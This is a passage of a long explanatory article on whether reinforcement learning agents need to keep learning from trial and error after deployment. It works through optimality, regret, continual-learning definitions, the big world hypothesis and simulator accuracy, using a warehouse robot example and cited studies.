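# Must a reinforcement learning agent keep learning from its own trial and error after deployment?

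## What the question means: learning, deployment and optimal behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high numerical reward. It differs from supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that include the right answer. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots, online advertising and the matching of drivers to passengers.

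Developers train most reinforcement learning agents, often in a simulator, and then deploy them with learning turned off. A smaller number keep learning from the results of their own actions after deployment. Researchers disagree about whether an agent must do this to behave optimally, partly because "learning", "deployment" and "optimal" each have more than one meaning in this literature. The answer depends on which meanings are used.

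### The agent and its problem

Suppose a robot carries bins from warehouse shelves to a packing table. The robot's control program is the agent. The environment is everything outside the program, including the shelves, the floor, people, other vehicles and the robot's own battery. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and then receives a reward, a number the designers use to express what they want. The reward might be one point for every bin the robot delivers, minus a little for every second it takes. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A simple policy uses only the current observation, but a policy can also take the whole history into account.

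The usual mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives the reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. If the robot is in aisle 7 with its battery half charged, it makes no difference how it got there. Often the sensors reveal only part of the state. For example, the robot may not be able to see round a corner. In such partially observable problems, a good policy usually needs memory.

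The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards. Kevin Murphy, in the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes it with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-point reward is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. The value of a policy, $V_\pi(s)$, is the average return from following the policy from state $s$.

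### Why an agent has to explore

Suppose the robot has two routes to the packing table. The long route takes 60 seconds at every site. The short route runs past a loading dock and takes 40 seconds at sites where the dock is quiet and 100 seconds at sites where it is busy. A robot that takes the long route records 60 seconds and learns nothing about the short one. Throughout reinforcement learning, the environment returns only the result of the action that the agent took. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program that learns to recognise cats in photographs gets the correct label whatever it guessed. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, name this as a major difference between the two: the reinforcement learner "must explicitly explore its environment".

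Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from it, while exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present information. They conflict because the robot can take only one route per trip. A common compromise, the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two routes, the robot takes the worse-looking route on about 5 trips in 100, indefinitely. At a site with a busy dock, this wastes an average of 2 seconds per trip, long after the robot has learned that the dock is busy. Designers can eliminate this waste by shrinking $\epsilon$ towards zero over time.

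### Passive data, deployment and memory

The question involves three separate matters: where the agent's experience comes from, when the agent gets it, and which part of the agent changes as a result. People often conflate these by framing the question as a choice between "offline" and "online" learning.

Experience can come from passive data or from interaction. A log of last year's trips by human drivers is passive data; the agent can study it but cannot try another route to see what would have happened. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies this setting, called offline learning, because trial and error in driving, lending and medicine may be costly, dangerous or infeasible. It also shows how a log can mislead. In airline sales records, prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner may conclude that higher prices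 sell more tickets. Similarly, if the warehouse drivers took the short route only when they could see that the dock was quiet, a robot that cannot see the dock will wrongly learn from their log that the route is reliably fast. Taking the short route once at a busy hour would correct this error.

The agent can gain experience through trial and error before or after deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, define deployment as the integration of a trained policy into its intended operating environment, where it makes decisions in the real world. A robot practising in a simulator, for example, is learning by trial and error before deployment. Behdin and colleagues write that developers train policies "offline" through simulation, self-play or expert demonstrations, whereas Shao uses "offline" for learning from a fixed dataset with no trials. "Offline training is not enough"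 can therefore mean that training before deployment is not enough or that learning from a fixed dataset is not enough, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

Retraining is a borderline case. Suppose the warehouse company collects its robots' logs, trains a new version every quarter and installs it. Each new version has improved from the results of actions in use, so this is also learning after deployment, in slow batches. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as a learning rule, but object that people, not the agent, usually decide when it happens and in which direction.

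An agent that keeps learning may change its weights or only its memory. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three places where a robot can store what it learns in use: an external memory, separate add-on modules, or the shared weights. Each option has drawbacks, such as the need for storage, retrieval or checking, or interference with older skills. A warehouse robot could keep the note "short route slow at this site" in memory and consult it before every trip, without changing any weights. A policy whose weights no longer change is called a frozen policy, even if its memory still changes. If such a policy behaves differently because of what is in its memory or its input, that is in-context adaptation.

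*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes language-model agents built in this way. After each task, the system condenses feedback, such as whether the customer accepted the solution or a colleague had to edit the draft, into short written insights. It stores these and retrieves them when a similar task comes up. The usual tests would miss any gain because they wipe the agent's memory between attempts, so the paper uses a modified benchmark of banking tasks in which memory starts empty and persists over four attempts at each task. It uses memory rather than weight updates because updates need training infrastructure, risk catastrophic forgetting (new skills overwriting old ones), and require a new safety evaluation each time.

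### AlphaGo and other familiar systems

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, is probably the best-known product of trial-and-error learning. All of that learning came before the match. The company first trained a network to imitate human players using a database of around 30 million recorded moves, which is passive data. It then had versions of the program play one another repeatedly, which is interaction. According to Behdin and colleagues, the policy stayed fixed during the match. AlphaGo won four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*), and its loss in the fourth game did not change its weights for the fifth. During play, the program searched ahead through possible continuations by calculating from what it had already learned.

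In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the passive data, the human games, and learned from self-play alone. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. All of its trial and error still took place before deployment. AlphaGo is therefore strong evidence that interaction helps an agent learn, but it gives no evidence that the agent must keep learning that way after deployment. Go is also unusually well suited to training before deployment, because its rules never change and a computer can reproduce the game exactly. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, were also trained first and then frozen.

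Other systems keep learning after deployment. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, updates its weights from users' responses to its suggestions, with new versions released throughout the day. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching system that uses the matches it has just made to update its estimates of each match's value. The systems most similar to the warehouse robot are in *Learning While Deploying* (2026), where a fleet of robots works at real tasks, pools its experience and receives an improved shared policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to training fleets of up to 96 robots, without additional demonstrations from human experts.

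| System | Source of experience | When it learns | What changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket pricing from sales records | Passive data | Before deployment | Nothing |
| AlphaGo | Recorded games, then self-play | Before deployment | Nothing |
| Agents in *Learning on the Job* | Feedback on their own work | After deployment | Memory |
| Cursor Tab | Users' responses to its suggestions | After deployment | Weights |
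| Lyft's matching system | Results of its own matches | After deployment | Value estimates |
| Robots in *Learning While Deploying* | Their own trials, with human interventions | After deployment | Shared weights |

The "when" column gives the stage that distinguishes each system. Most agents that learn while in use start from a policy or model trained beforehand.

### Four meanings of "optimal"

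In the plainest sense, an optimal policy is the best one for an environment whose workings are fully known. It maximises the expected return from the starting state,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,[V_\pi(s_0)],$$

and its value satisfies Bellman's equation, which builds the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V^*(s')] \big).$$

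If the environment is known and the number of states is manageable, a computer can solve this equation directly. For a warehouse with a quiet dock, the solution is to take the short route on every trip. For one with a busy dock, it is to take the long route. A robot with the right solution installed gains nothing from further learning. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a 2007 checkers engine whose makers provably solved the game, so more experience could not raise its win rate.

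Usually the developers do not know which environment the agent will meet. They may still be able to say how likely each possibility is, and a Bayes-optimal agent is the one that does best on average over those possibilities. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a choice among learning algorithms $\mathcal{A}$, given a prior $P_0$, meaning the probabilities that the agent starts with:

$$\mathcal{A}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P_0} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{M,\mathcal{A}} \Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \Big] \Big].$$

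The inner average runs over what can happen in one environment $M$, the outer average over the environments.

Suppose 30% of the company's sites have a quiet dock, and the robot's goal is to save time. Its first trip by the short route would take 82 seconds on average (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100), 22 more than the long route. But if the dock is quiet, the robot saves 20 seconds on every later trip, an expected gain of 6 seconds per trip. A robot with five or more trips ahead should therefore try the short route once, keep using it if it is fast, and otherwise go back to the long route. With only four trips ahead, it should not experiment, because the expected gain over the three later trips is only 18 seconds. Over 100 trips, trying the short route once and then choosing the faster route saves 572 seconds on average compared with always taking the long route.

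This robot has to learn after deployment, because no one can tell it in advance what its first trip will show. Yet its developers could write the whole rule beforehand and freeze it, since only one remembered fact changes in use. The general theory likewise adds the agent's current beliefs to the state and looks for the best fixed policy over situations and beliefs together, so learning becomes a kind of planning. The obstacle is computing that policy, because for $n$ routes that each either succeed or fail, over $h$ trips, the number of possible belief states grows on the order of $h^{2n}$. With ten routes and 100 trips, that is about $10^{40}$.

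Regret offers a standard that needs no prior. It is the reward that an agent loses compared with one that had the best policy for this environment from the start. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) measures it by episode, an episode being one complete run of the task, and adds it up over $L$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(M, \mathcal{A}, L) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big( V^*_M - V^{\mathcal{A}}_{M,\ell} \big).$$

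A reasonable algorithm may make mistakes, but its regret divided by $L$ should fall to zero as $L$ grows. This is what "optimal in the limit" means. For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the best achievable worst-case regret after $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, an agent that runs four times as long halves its average regret.

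The robot that tries the short route once passes this test because it loses at most 40 seconds on one trip and nothing afterwards. The robot that always takes the long route fails because at a quiet-dock site it loses 20 seconds on every trip for ever. As long as both kinds of site remain possible, no policy can pass without using its own results, so this standard requires learning after deployment. The standard also depends on one bad trial doing no lasting damage, which would not hold if the short route had an unguarded drop beside it.

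Bayes-optimal behaviour does not guarantee vanishing regret. Suppose that only one site in a thousand has a quiet dock and that the robot discounts each later trip by 1%. Trying the short route now loses about 40 seconds on average, while the expected future savings, after discounting, total about 2 seconds. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore never tries it, even with endless trips ahead. If the robot is in one of the rare warehouses with a quiet dock, its average regret never falls. This is not an error, because Bayes-optimal behaviour maximises average performance over the sites the company expects. Only a robot with vanishing regret has a guarantee for every site, however rare.

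If the dock changes from quiet to busy and back, no single policy is best throughout, so theorists measure regret against the best policy at each moment. A robot that gets no advance notice of the changes has to keep checking for them. Researchers call a problem continual reinforcement learning when the best agents never stop learning.

Under the fourth meaning, optimal behaviour is the best that any agent of the same size can achieve, because real programs have finite memory and computing time and the best policy may not fit. Suppose the dock is quiet for the first 50 of a day's 100 trips and busy for the rest. A robot with a trip counter and room for two rules can take the short route, then the long one, and finish in 5,000 seconds without learning anything. A smaller robot has room only for the name of its current route. If that entry is frozen, the best choice is the long route, and the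 day takes 6,000 seconds. If the robot starts each morning with the short route and may overwrite the entry after a slow trip, the day takes 5,040 seconds. The warehouse is the same in all three cases, so the smaller robot needs to learn because its memory is limited. In a program this simple, it hardly matters whether the entry is called a weight or a memory. Behdin and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that whether a problem requires endless learning depends on which policies the agent can represent and how it searches among them.

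### Necessary somewhere, or necessary in most places

The example of the two routes shows that learning after deployment is sometimes necessary, and the checkers engine shows that it is not always necessary. Neither example shows how common cases like it are among the systems that companies run.

Arguments about real deployments often treat a reason for learning as a reason for learning after deployment. In 2016 Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that every house differs in layout and furniture and changes from day to day, so nobody could "pre-program a robot with the solution". That is a good reason to prefer learning to hand-written rules, but the robot may not need to learn in the customer's house. It could practise in thousands of simulated houses and arrive with a frozen policy that copes with an unfamiliar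 house.

Behdin and colleagues explicitly make the stronger claim that in most real-world deployments the optimal policy is out of practical reach, so an agent that still receives a trustworthy reward signal should never stop learning. They base "most" on the complexity of the world, and illustrate it with Cursor Tab, Lyft and the difficulty of moving robots from simulators to real floors. They picked those cases because they fit, so the cases are not evidence of what share of deployments resemble them. Not every deployed agent receives a reliable reward signal, either. A warehouse scanner registers every bin that arrives, but a robot vacuum cleaner in a private home gets sporadic feedback at best, and without any reward signal it has nothing to learn from, however much it would benefit.

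## The case that a deployed agent must keep learning

Behdin and colleagues' claim that most deployed agents should never stop learning belongs to an older school of thought centred at the University of Alberta. The school's best-known member is Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton wrote with Bowling and Pilarski, sets out the school's programme, which has no special training phase. The agent learns at every time step, more slowly about parts of the environment that appear stable and faster again when they start to change.

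### Experience in place of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should produce their own data by acting, over streams of experience that last for months or years. They say that a model can become competent at many things by imitating people, but that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, and none of it contains discoveries that nobody has made yet. They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure what actually happened. For example, if a health assistant recommends an exercise plan and its reward comes from the user's resting heart rate and sleep over the following months, it can discover a plan whose merits experts fail to see, which it couldn't do if an expert scored the plan on reading it.

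The essay's main evidence comes from systems that learned before deployment. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go through self-play. These results, like AlphaGo's, show that an agent can learn things through interaction that people haven't written down, but they don't show that it must keep learning after deployment.

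Silver and Sutton give a different argument for learning after deployment, which is that some of the information an agent needs does not exist during training. Nobody can record in advance how a particular user will sleep after six months of advice. Hardware breaks, a pandemic changes how people live, and a fixed system that doesn't know about such events becomes "maladapted to the changing world". This is a sound reason for an agent to respond to what happens after deployment, but it doesn't settle how. A footnote in the essay counts adaptation "by any means" as learning, including in-context adaptation, so a frozen policy with a good memory would qualify. Sutton has since taken a stricter view. When the interviewer in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* pointed out that today's assistants form memories of their users, Sutton replied that "their weights never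 change".

### A world larger than any agent

The school's central idea is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed, another of Sutton's former students, wrote up with Sutton in 2024. The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal policy. This summary comes from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's announcement of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023).

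Sutton argues that an agent must keep learning endlessly because the world contains many other complicated agents, so no single agent can model all of it accurately. The agent has to use severe approximations, and an approximation that fits one part of the world closely will fit other parts badly. Since the agent is in only one part at any moment, it does best with an approximation tuned to that part, which it must retune as it moves on.

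Suppose the warehouse robot works in a building with 5,000 aisles but can store details of only 50, such as which shelves stick out and where the floor is slippery. Its developers could fill that space before deployment and freeze it, but they would have to pick 50 aisles or store a vague average of all of them. A robot that overwrites its notes as it works can always hold details of the aisles it is working in this week. It has this advantage even if nothing in the building changes, so the argument goes further than the familiar one that agents must keep learning because the world keeps changing.

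Sutton argues that more practice in simulators would not replace learning after deployment, because a simulator is a small program and so produces a small world, which will be wrong about details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors. Javed adds that somebody has to know what to simulate. To train an echolocating drone in simulation, for example, a company would first have to hire experts who already understood the problem.

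The interviewer then raised self-driving cars, which several newer companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, watched the cars fail on real roads, corrected the simulators and tried again. On this account, people were learning from deployment on the car's behalf. That is probably right, but if engineers can make the simulators accurate enough, the car itself need not learn on the road. The open question is then how many problems justify the expense of such a team. Javed accepts any amount of training before deployment, but thinks the agent should keep learning afterwards. He and Sutton have a commercial stake in this view, since they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

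### What it means never to stop learning

So far "never stops learning" has been an informal phrase. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make it exact. They start with the history, the complete sequence of actions and observations up to now:

$$h_t = a_0\, o_1\, a_1\, o_2 \dots a_{t-1}\, o_t.$$

An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and gives the probability of each next observation. Because these probabilities can depend on the whole history, the definition covers worlds that change over time. An agent, written $\lambda$, is a function that takes a history and gives the probability of each action. Agent and policy are therefore the same thing here, and one fixed function $\lambda$ can describe an agent that never stops learning.

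To separate learning from mere behaviour, Abel and colleagues introduce an agent basis, $\Lambda_B$, a set of simpler agents that serve as building blocks. For a neural network, the basis might contain one agent for every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule, $\sigma$, looks at the history and picks the base agent that acts next, so that

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h).$$

The inner part, $\sigma(h)$, is the base agent that the rule has picked, and that base agent then maps the same history to an action. In the neural network, gradient descent plays the part of $\sigma$: after each experience it moves to another setting of the weights. The paper proves that every agent fits this description, for infinitely many choices of basis. Any agent can therefore be treated as searching through a set of simpler ones, and the search either ends or goes on for ever. It ends if, after some history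 $h$, the agent acts exactly like one base agent whatever happens next:

$$\exists\, h \;\; \exists\, \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \;\; \forall\, h' : \quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh').$$

If no possible history has this property, the agent is a continual learner relative to that basis. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all its best agents are continual learners.

In the warehouse example, the dock is quiet for the first 50 of each day's 100 trips and busy for the rest. The basis here contains two base agents, "always short" and "always long". The short route averages 70 seconds per trip and the long route 60, while an agent that switches between them twice a day averages 50. Any agent that settles on one base agent will average at least 60 seconds, so the best agents never settle and the problem is continual.

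If the designer adds a third base agent, "short for the first 50 trips of the day, then long", the best behaviour is now a member of the basis. An agent can pick it and stop searching, so the problem is no longer continual, even though the warehouse and the robot's movements are the same. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis.

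They deny that this makes the definition meaningless. In practice, designers cannot choose any basis they like, because they can only build networks of limited size and search them with methods that run fast enough. This defence is fair, but it means two people who agree about every movement of the robot can still disagree about whether it is learning.

The paper also reports an experiment. The environment is a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step there is a chance of one in a thousand that the version will switch, and the agent sees its position but not which version is in force. Two agents use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ after observation $o$, and corrects it after every step:

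$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha \big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a) \big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how strongly new experience overrides old. One agent keeps it at 0.1 throughout, so after 22 updates the original estimate has only about a tenth of its initial weight. The other shrinks it towards zero, as textbooks recommend for a stable problem, so new experience changes its estimates less and less. Both take a random action 15% of the time. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned the higher average reward.

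Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising. The losing agent commits to one policy in a world where no single policy stays best, so the experiment illustrates the definition but doesn't test it. A stronger rival would infer from its latest rewards which of the ten versions was active, then use a policy prepared for that version. It would count as a continual learner because it would keep switching between base agents, even though its developers could have fixed all its weights in advance.

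### Tracking in a world that stays the same

Few people would deny that an agent has to adapt when the rules keep changing. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) argues that continual adjustment can beat settling on one solution even when the rules never change. The paper distinguishes converging, where an algorithm approaches the single best solution and stays there, from tracking, where it keeps following whatever solution is best at the moment.

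Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives the details of the simplest demonstration. An agent wanders at random among 20 positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. From time to time it looks at the colour, and before each look it has to predict the probability of black. It cannot see its position, and its entire adjustable memory is one number, $w$, which it turns into a prediction $y$ between 0 and 1. After each look it corrects the number:

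$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - y),$$

where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white. Suppose $\alpha$ is 4 and the agent starts at $w = 0$, which means a prediction of 50%. A first sight of black raises the prediction to 88%, and a second to 92%. When the agent crosses into the white region, one look brings the prediction down to 23%.

The best fixed value of $w$ is zero, because the agent spends half its time in each region. A converging agent therefore predicts 50% for ever. Koop scored the predictions by cross-entropy loss, which is low when the agent gives a high probability to the colour it then sees. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability that the agent gave to the right colour.

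| Agent | Share of steps on which it looks | Best step size | Loss per look | Typical probability for the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | Any | Shrinks to zero | 0.69 | 50% |
| Tracking | 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Tracking | 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Tracking | 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 64% |

Tracking works here because the agent's recent past predicts its near future. If it has just seen black, it is probably still in the black region. The advantage shrinks as looks become rarer, and with very large step sizes tracking did worse than the fixed prediction, because the agent's prediction came to favour one colour so strongly that it took many looks to reverse. A limited agent thus gains from tracking only when its successive observations are related. If each observation is independent of the last, a small memory is just as much of a handicap, but continual adjustment does not reduce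 it.

The number $w$ also acts as a memory. A frozen rule that stored the last colour it saw and predicted that colour again would exploit the same pattern. Koop notes that an agent with enough memory to represent its position could solve the task completely. The experiment shows that something in the agent has to keep changing. It has to be a learned parameter only because this agent has nowhere else to record the past.

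The larger demonstration used Go on a five-by-five board. One program learned a single way of evaluating positions until it converged, then played with it. The other, the tracking program, started every game with no knowledge and learned at each position by simulating games from there. It won most of the games between them, despite less total learning time. Both programs evaluated a position by adding up scores for small patterns of stones, which is too crude a method to judge every position correctly. The tracking program only had to judge positions that could still arise in the current game. A program that combined lasting scores with temporary ones played better than either kind alone.

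This is good evidence that changing weights during use can help in a world whose rules are fixed. But the program learned only from games it played in its own simulator, not from its real moves, so this isn't evidence for trial and error after deployment. An agent with an accurate simulator can get the benefits of tracking without experimenting on the world. The case for trial and error after deployment therefore needs a further premise from the big world hypothesis, that such simulators are rarely available.

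### From a big world to deployed systems

Behdin and colleagues combine these ideas into a claim about products that companies run. They call a deployment "measurable" when two conditions hold. The agent cannot reach the optimal policy, either because its network cannot represent it or because time, computing power or data run out first. And a reward signal still arrives that shows how well the agent is doing. In measurable deployment, they argue, the best agents never stop learning. They give four reasons why the world such an agent meets keeps shifting:

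- The agent's own actions alter it, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes.
- It changes independently of the agent, through seasons, markets or ageing hardware.
- The people in charge change their goals, for instance after a new regulation.
- The agent meets situations that its training never contained.

These reasons are not equally strong. For the first, Behdin and colleagues point out that every action lengthens the history, so the agent never faces exactly the same situation twice. But this is true of every environment, even a game of checkers, so it doesn't help identify which problems need endless learning. A policy trained in advance can also allow for the effects of its own actions, as a Go program allows for its opponent's replies. When goals change, the people who changed them know it and can retrain the agent without waiting for it to find out by trial and error.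 The stronger reasons are independent change and unforeseen situations, but their strength depends on how far a well-prepared policy generalises. Behdin and colleagues reply that broad training gives an agent a good start, but that the finite range of conditions in that training still limits it.

The paper's central inference, that the best agent cannot end its search if no policy within reach is optimal, also has a gap. Suppose the warehouse dock is quiet for 50 trips and then busy for good. Neither "always short" nor "always long" is best from the start, yet the best agent switches once, after trip 50, and never needs to switch again. Abel and colleagues prove that a problem is continual only if the basis contains no optimal policy, but this condition is not sufficient. The environment must also keep changing in ways that make switching worthwhile, so the argument depends on the four sources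 of change.

To show what such change does to a frozen policy, Behdin and colleagues built a test that they call the Rusting Pendulum. The agent applies torque to a hinged rod, trying to swing it up and hold it upright. Each step changes the rod's angular velocity $\dot\theta$ according to

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \dot\theta_t + \big( G_t + c A_t - b_t \dot\theta_t \big)\, \Delta t.$$

In the bracket, $G_t$ is the effect of gravity at the rod's current angle, and $cA_t$ is the effect of the agent's torque $A_t$. The rod's mass and length determine the constant $c$. The third term is friction in the joint, which the standard version of the task leaves out. Its coefficient $b_t$ grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, to imitate rust. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without letting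 it learn further.

Without rust, the later copies did as well as the agent that was still learning, because the best policy had stopped changing. With rust, the copies got worse as the joint stiffened, because they had never learned the larger torques a stiff joint requires. The learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

The experiment confirms that a policy fitted to one level of friction fails at another, but it did not test a policy prepared for rust in advance. Engineers who expected wear would vary the friction during training, and might give the policy a short memory so that it could judge the stiffness from how the rod had just moved. Changes that developers did not think of are harder for a frozen policy to handle, and a pendulum with one known form of wear does not test for them.

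The main evidence from real products is that the companies behind Cursor Tab and Lyft reported gains after their systems began learning in use. The paper also points to robots trained in simulators, which often fail on real floors because friction, camera images and sensor delays differ from those in the simulation. Better methods have cut the number of real grasps that one robot system needs from 580,000 to 5,000. Behdin and colleagues regard this as training that needs fewer real trials but does not solve the underlying problem, because the robot still stops learning once it is in service. Someone who thinks that training beforehand is enough could read the same figures as evidence that the gap between simulation and reality is closing.

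The paper is more moderate than its title. It concedes that a checkers engine that has solved the game has nothing left to learn, and that an agent that stays close enough to one good policy may also count as having stopped learning, since many real tasks have an acceptable range of performance. It also advises companies to check three things before investing in continual learning: whether the system still receives a reward signal, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A company is losing performance by keeping the policy fixed, according to the paper, only if all three answers are yes. The case for continual learning then depends on how quickly performance falls and what retraining costs, which a company can measure, rather than on whether an optimal policy exists in principle.

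### Do larger models weaken the argument?

If agents need to keep learning because they are small, bigger agents might not need to. In the warehouse, a robot with room for a trip counter and two rules needed no learning, while a robot with room for only one entry did. Neural networks have grown enormously since 2007, when a program for five-by-five Go was limited to scores for small patterns of stones. Every increase in size adds behaviours to the basis, and some problems that were continual for a small network will not be continual for a large one.

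Javed answers that the other agents in the world grow as well. He told Sequoia Capital that the two largest systems in existence could not model each other because they would be equally complex. That is true of complete models, but an agent seldom needs one. The checkers engine never loses, even though it cannot predict what its opponent is thinking. Javed's point applies best where reward depends on anticipating particular people or systems that are also adapting, as in trading or negotiation.

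*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general answer by treating the agent as part of its environment. Earlier work usually made the world "big" by capping the agent's memory or computing power, which looks arbitrary when developers can always buy more hardware. In this paper, the environment can carry out any computation, and each small region of it follows the same local rule. The example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern that occupies a finite part of the grid. However large the agent is, the grid is larger, and there are always sequences of observations and actions that the agent cannot produce.

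An embedded agent is smaller than its world, but that alone does not mean it must keep learning. The checkers engine also runs on a computer inside a much larger world. The need to keep learning depends on whether the part of the world that affects the agent's reward is too big for the agent, and embedding the agent does not determine that.

Lewandowski and colleagues do prove that an agent in their setting is suboptimal if it stops learning, but the proof concerns an objective of their own, which they call interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence $x$. Interactivity compares this length for the agent's future behaviour with and without knowledge of its past:

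$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

An agent scores close to zero if it repeats one action forever, because its future is simple to begin with, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires complicated behaviour that the agent's past does help predict.

No program can compute $K$ exactly, so the theorem uses a substitute built from prediction errors. The agent carries a predictor of its own future observations and actions. The agent's score is the error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the error it makes while it keeps learning. If the predictor does stop learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero, so the need for endless learning follows almost directly from the choice of objective. For ordinary reward, the paper only conjectures that an agent able to sustain a given level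 of interactivity can learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns the most reward. This conjecture is about what an agent can learn, so even if it is true, a reward-seeking agent may not have to keep learning.

Deep networks can fail when they keep learning, which is a practical difficulty for everyone who argues that deployed agents must do so. In the accompanying experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks to maximise interactivity in a setting where each agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Purely linear networks, which can represent far less, did not collapse, and they improved as layers were added. Javed likewise told Sequoia Capital that updating a large model on one example at a time destroys much of what it has already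 learned, and that Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users before each update. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved by giving every weight its own step size and regularly adding new units with random weights, and he expects to need a couple of years to make this work well.

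## The case that training before deployment is enough

Deep networks that keep learning can lose skills they already have. Developers can avoid this by finishing the training before the agent starts work. In a simulator, a robot can crash ten thousand times without damaging anything, and once its developers freeze the policy, they can test exactly what they will install. Practice in a simulator is also faster. Jeen's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), points out that agents typically need billions of interactions to solve a hard problem, and that collecting them in the physical world would take hundreds of years.

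### How accurate the simulator has to be

Suppose that at each step the simulator and the real world, given the same situation and action, produce different results with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Over a task of $H$ steps, a policy's simulated run then departs from its real run with probability at most $H\varepsilon$. If returns lie between 0 and $R$, the policy's average return in the simulator is within $H\varepsilon R$ of its real average. The simulator can overrate its favourite policy $\hat\pi$ by this amount and underrate the truly best policy $\pi^*$ by the same amount, so

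$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le 2H\varepsilon R.$$

If a task takes 1,000 steps and the simulator errs at most once in 100,000 steps, the frozen policy loses at most 2% of the maximum return. With a perfect simulator it loses nothing, so learning after deployment could not improve it.

Engineers can get close to this where they know the rules or the physics. Behdin and colleagues list several frozen policies that worked in practice, including controllers for stratospheric balloons (2020) and tokamaks (2022), ring-shaped fusion reactors that hold hot plasma in place with magnets. They object that in each case the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or the deployment was too short or too local for much to change. Their description is fair, but these are also the conditions under which training beforehand is enough.

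Jeen's thesis directly compares learning before deployment with learning after it. The controllers ran the heating and ventilation of three simulated buildings for a year, aiming for low carbon emissions and a comfortable temperature. One agent practised for ten simulated years in each building and had settled on a policy before the test began. Another, called PEARL, started with no data. It explored the building for three hours, fitted a model of how the building responds, and updated that model at the end of every day. A third controller followed ordinary fixed rules. The table gives emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

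| Building | Ten years' practice first | Learning only in use (PEARL) | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use building, Athens | 45.5 | 46.7 | 68.1 |
| Offices, Athens | 8.1 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Seminar centre, Billund | 19.8 | 20.0 | 19.7 |

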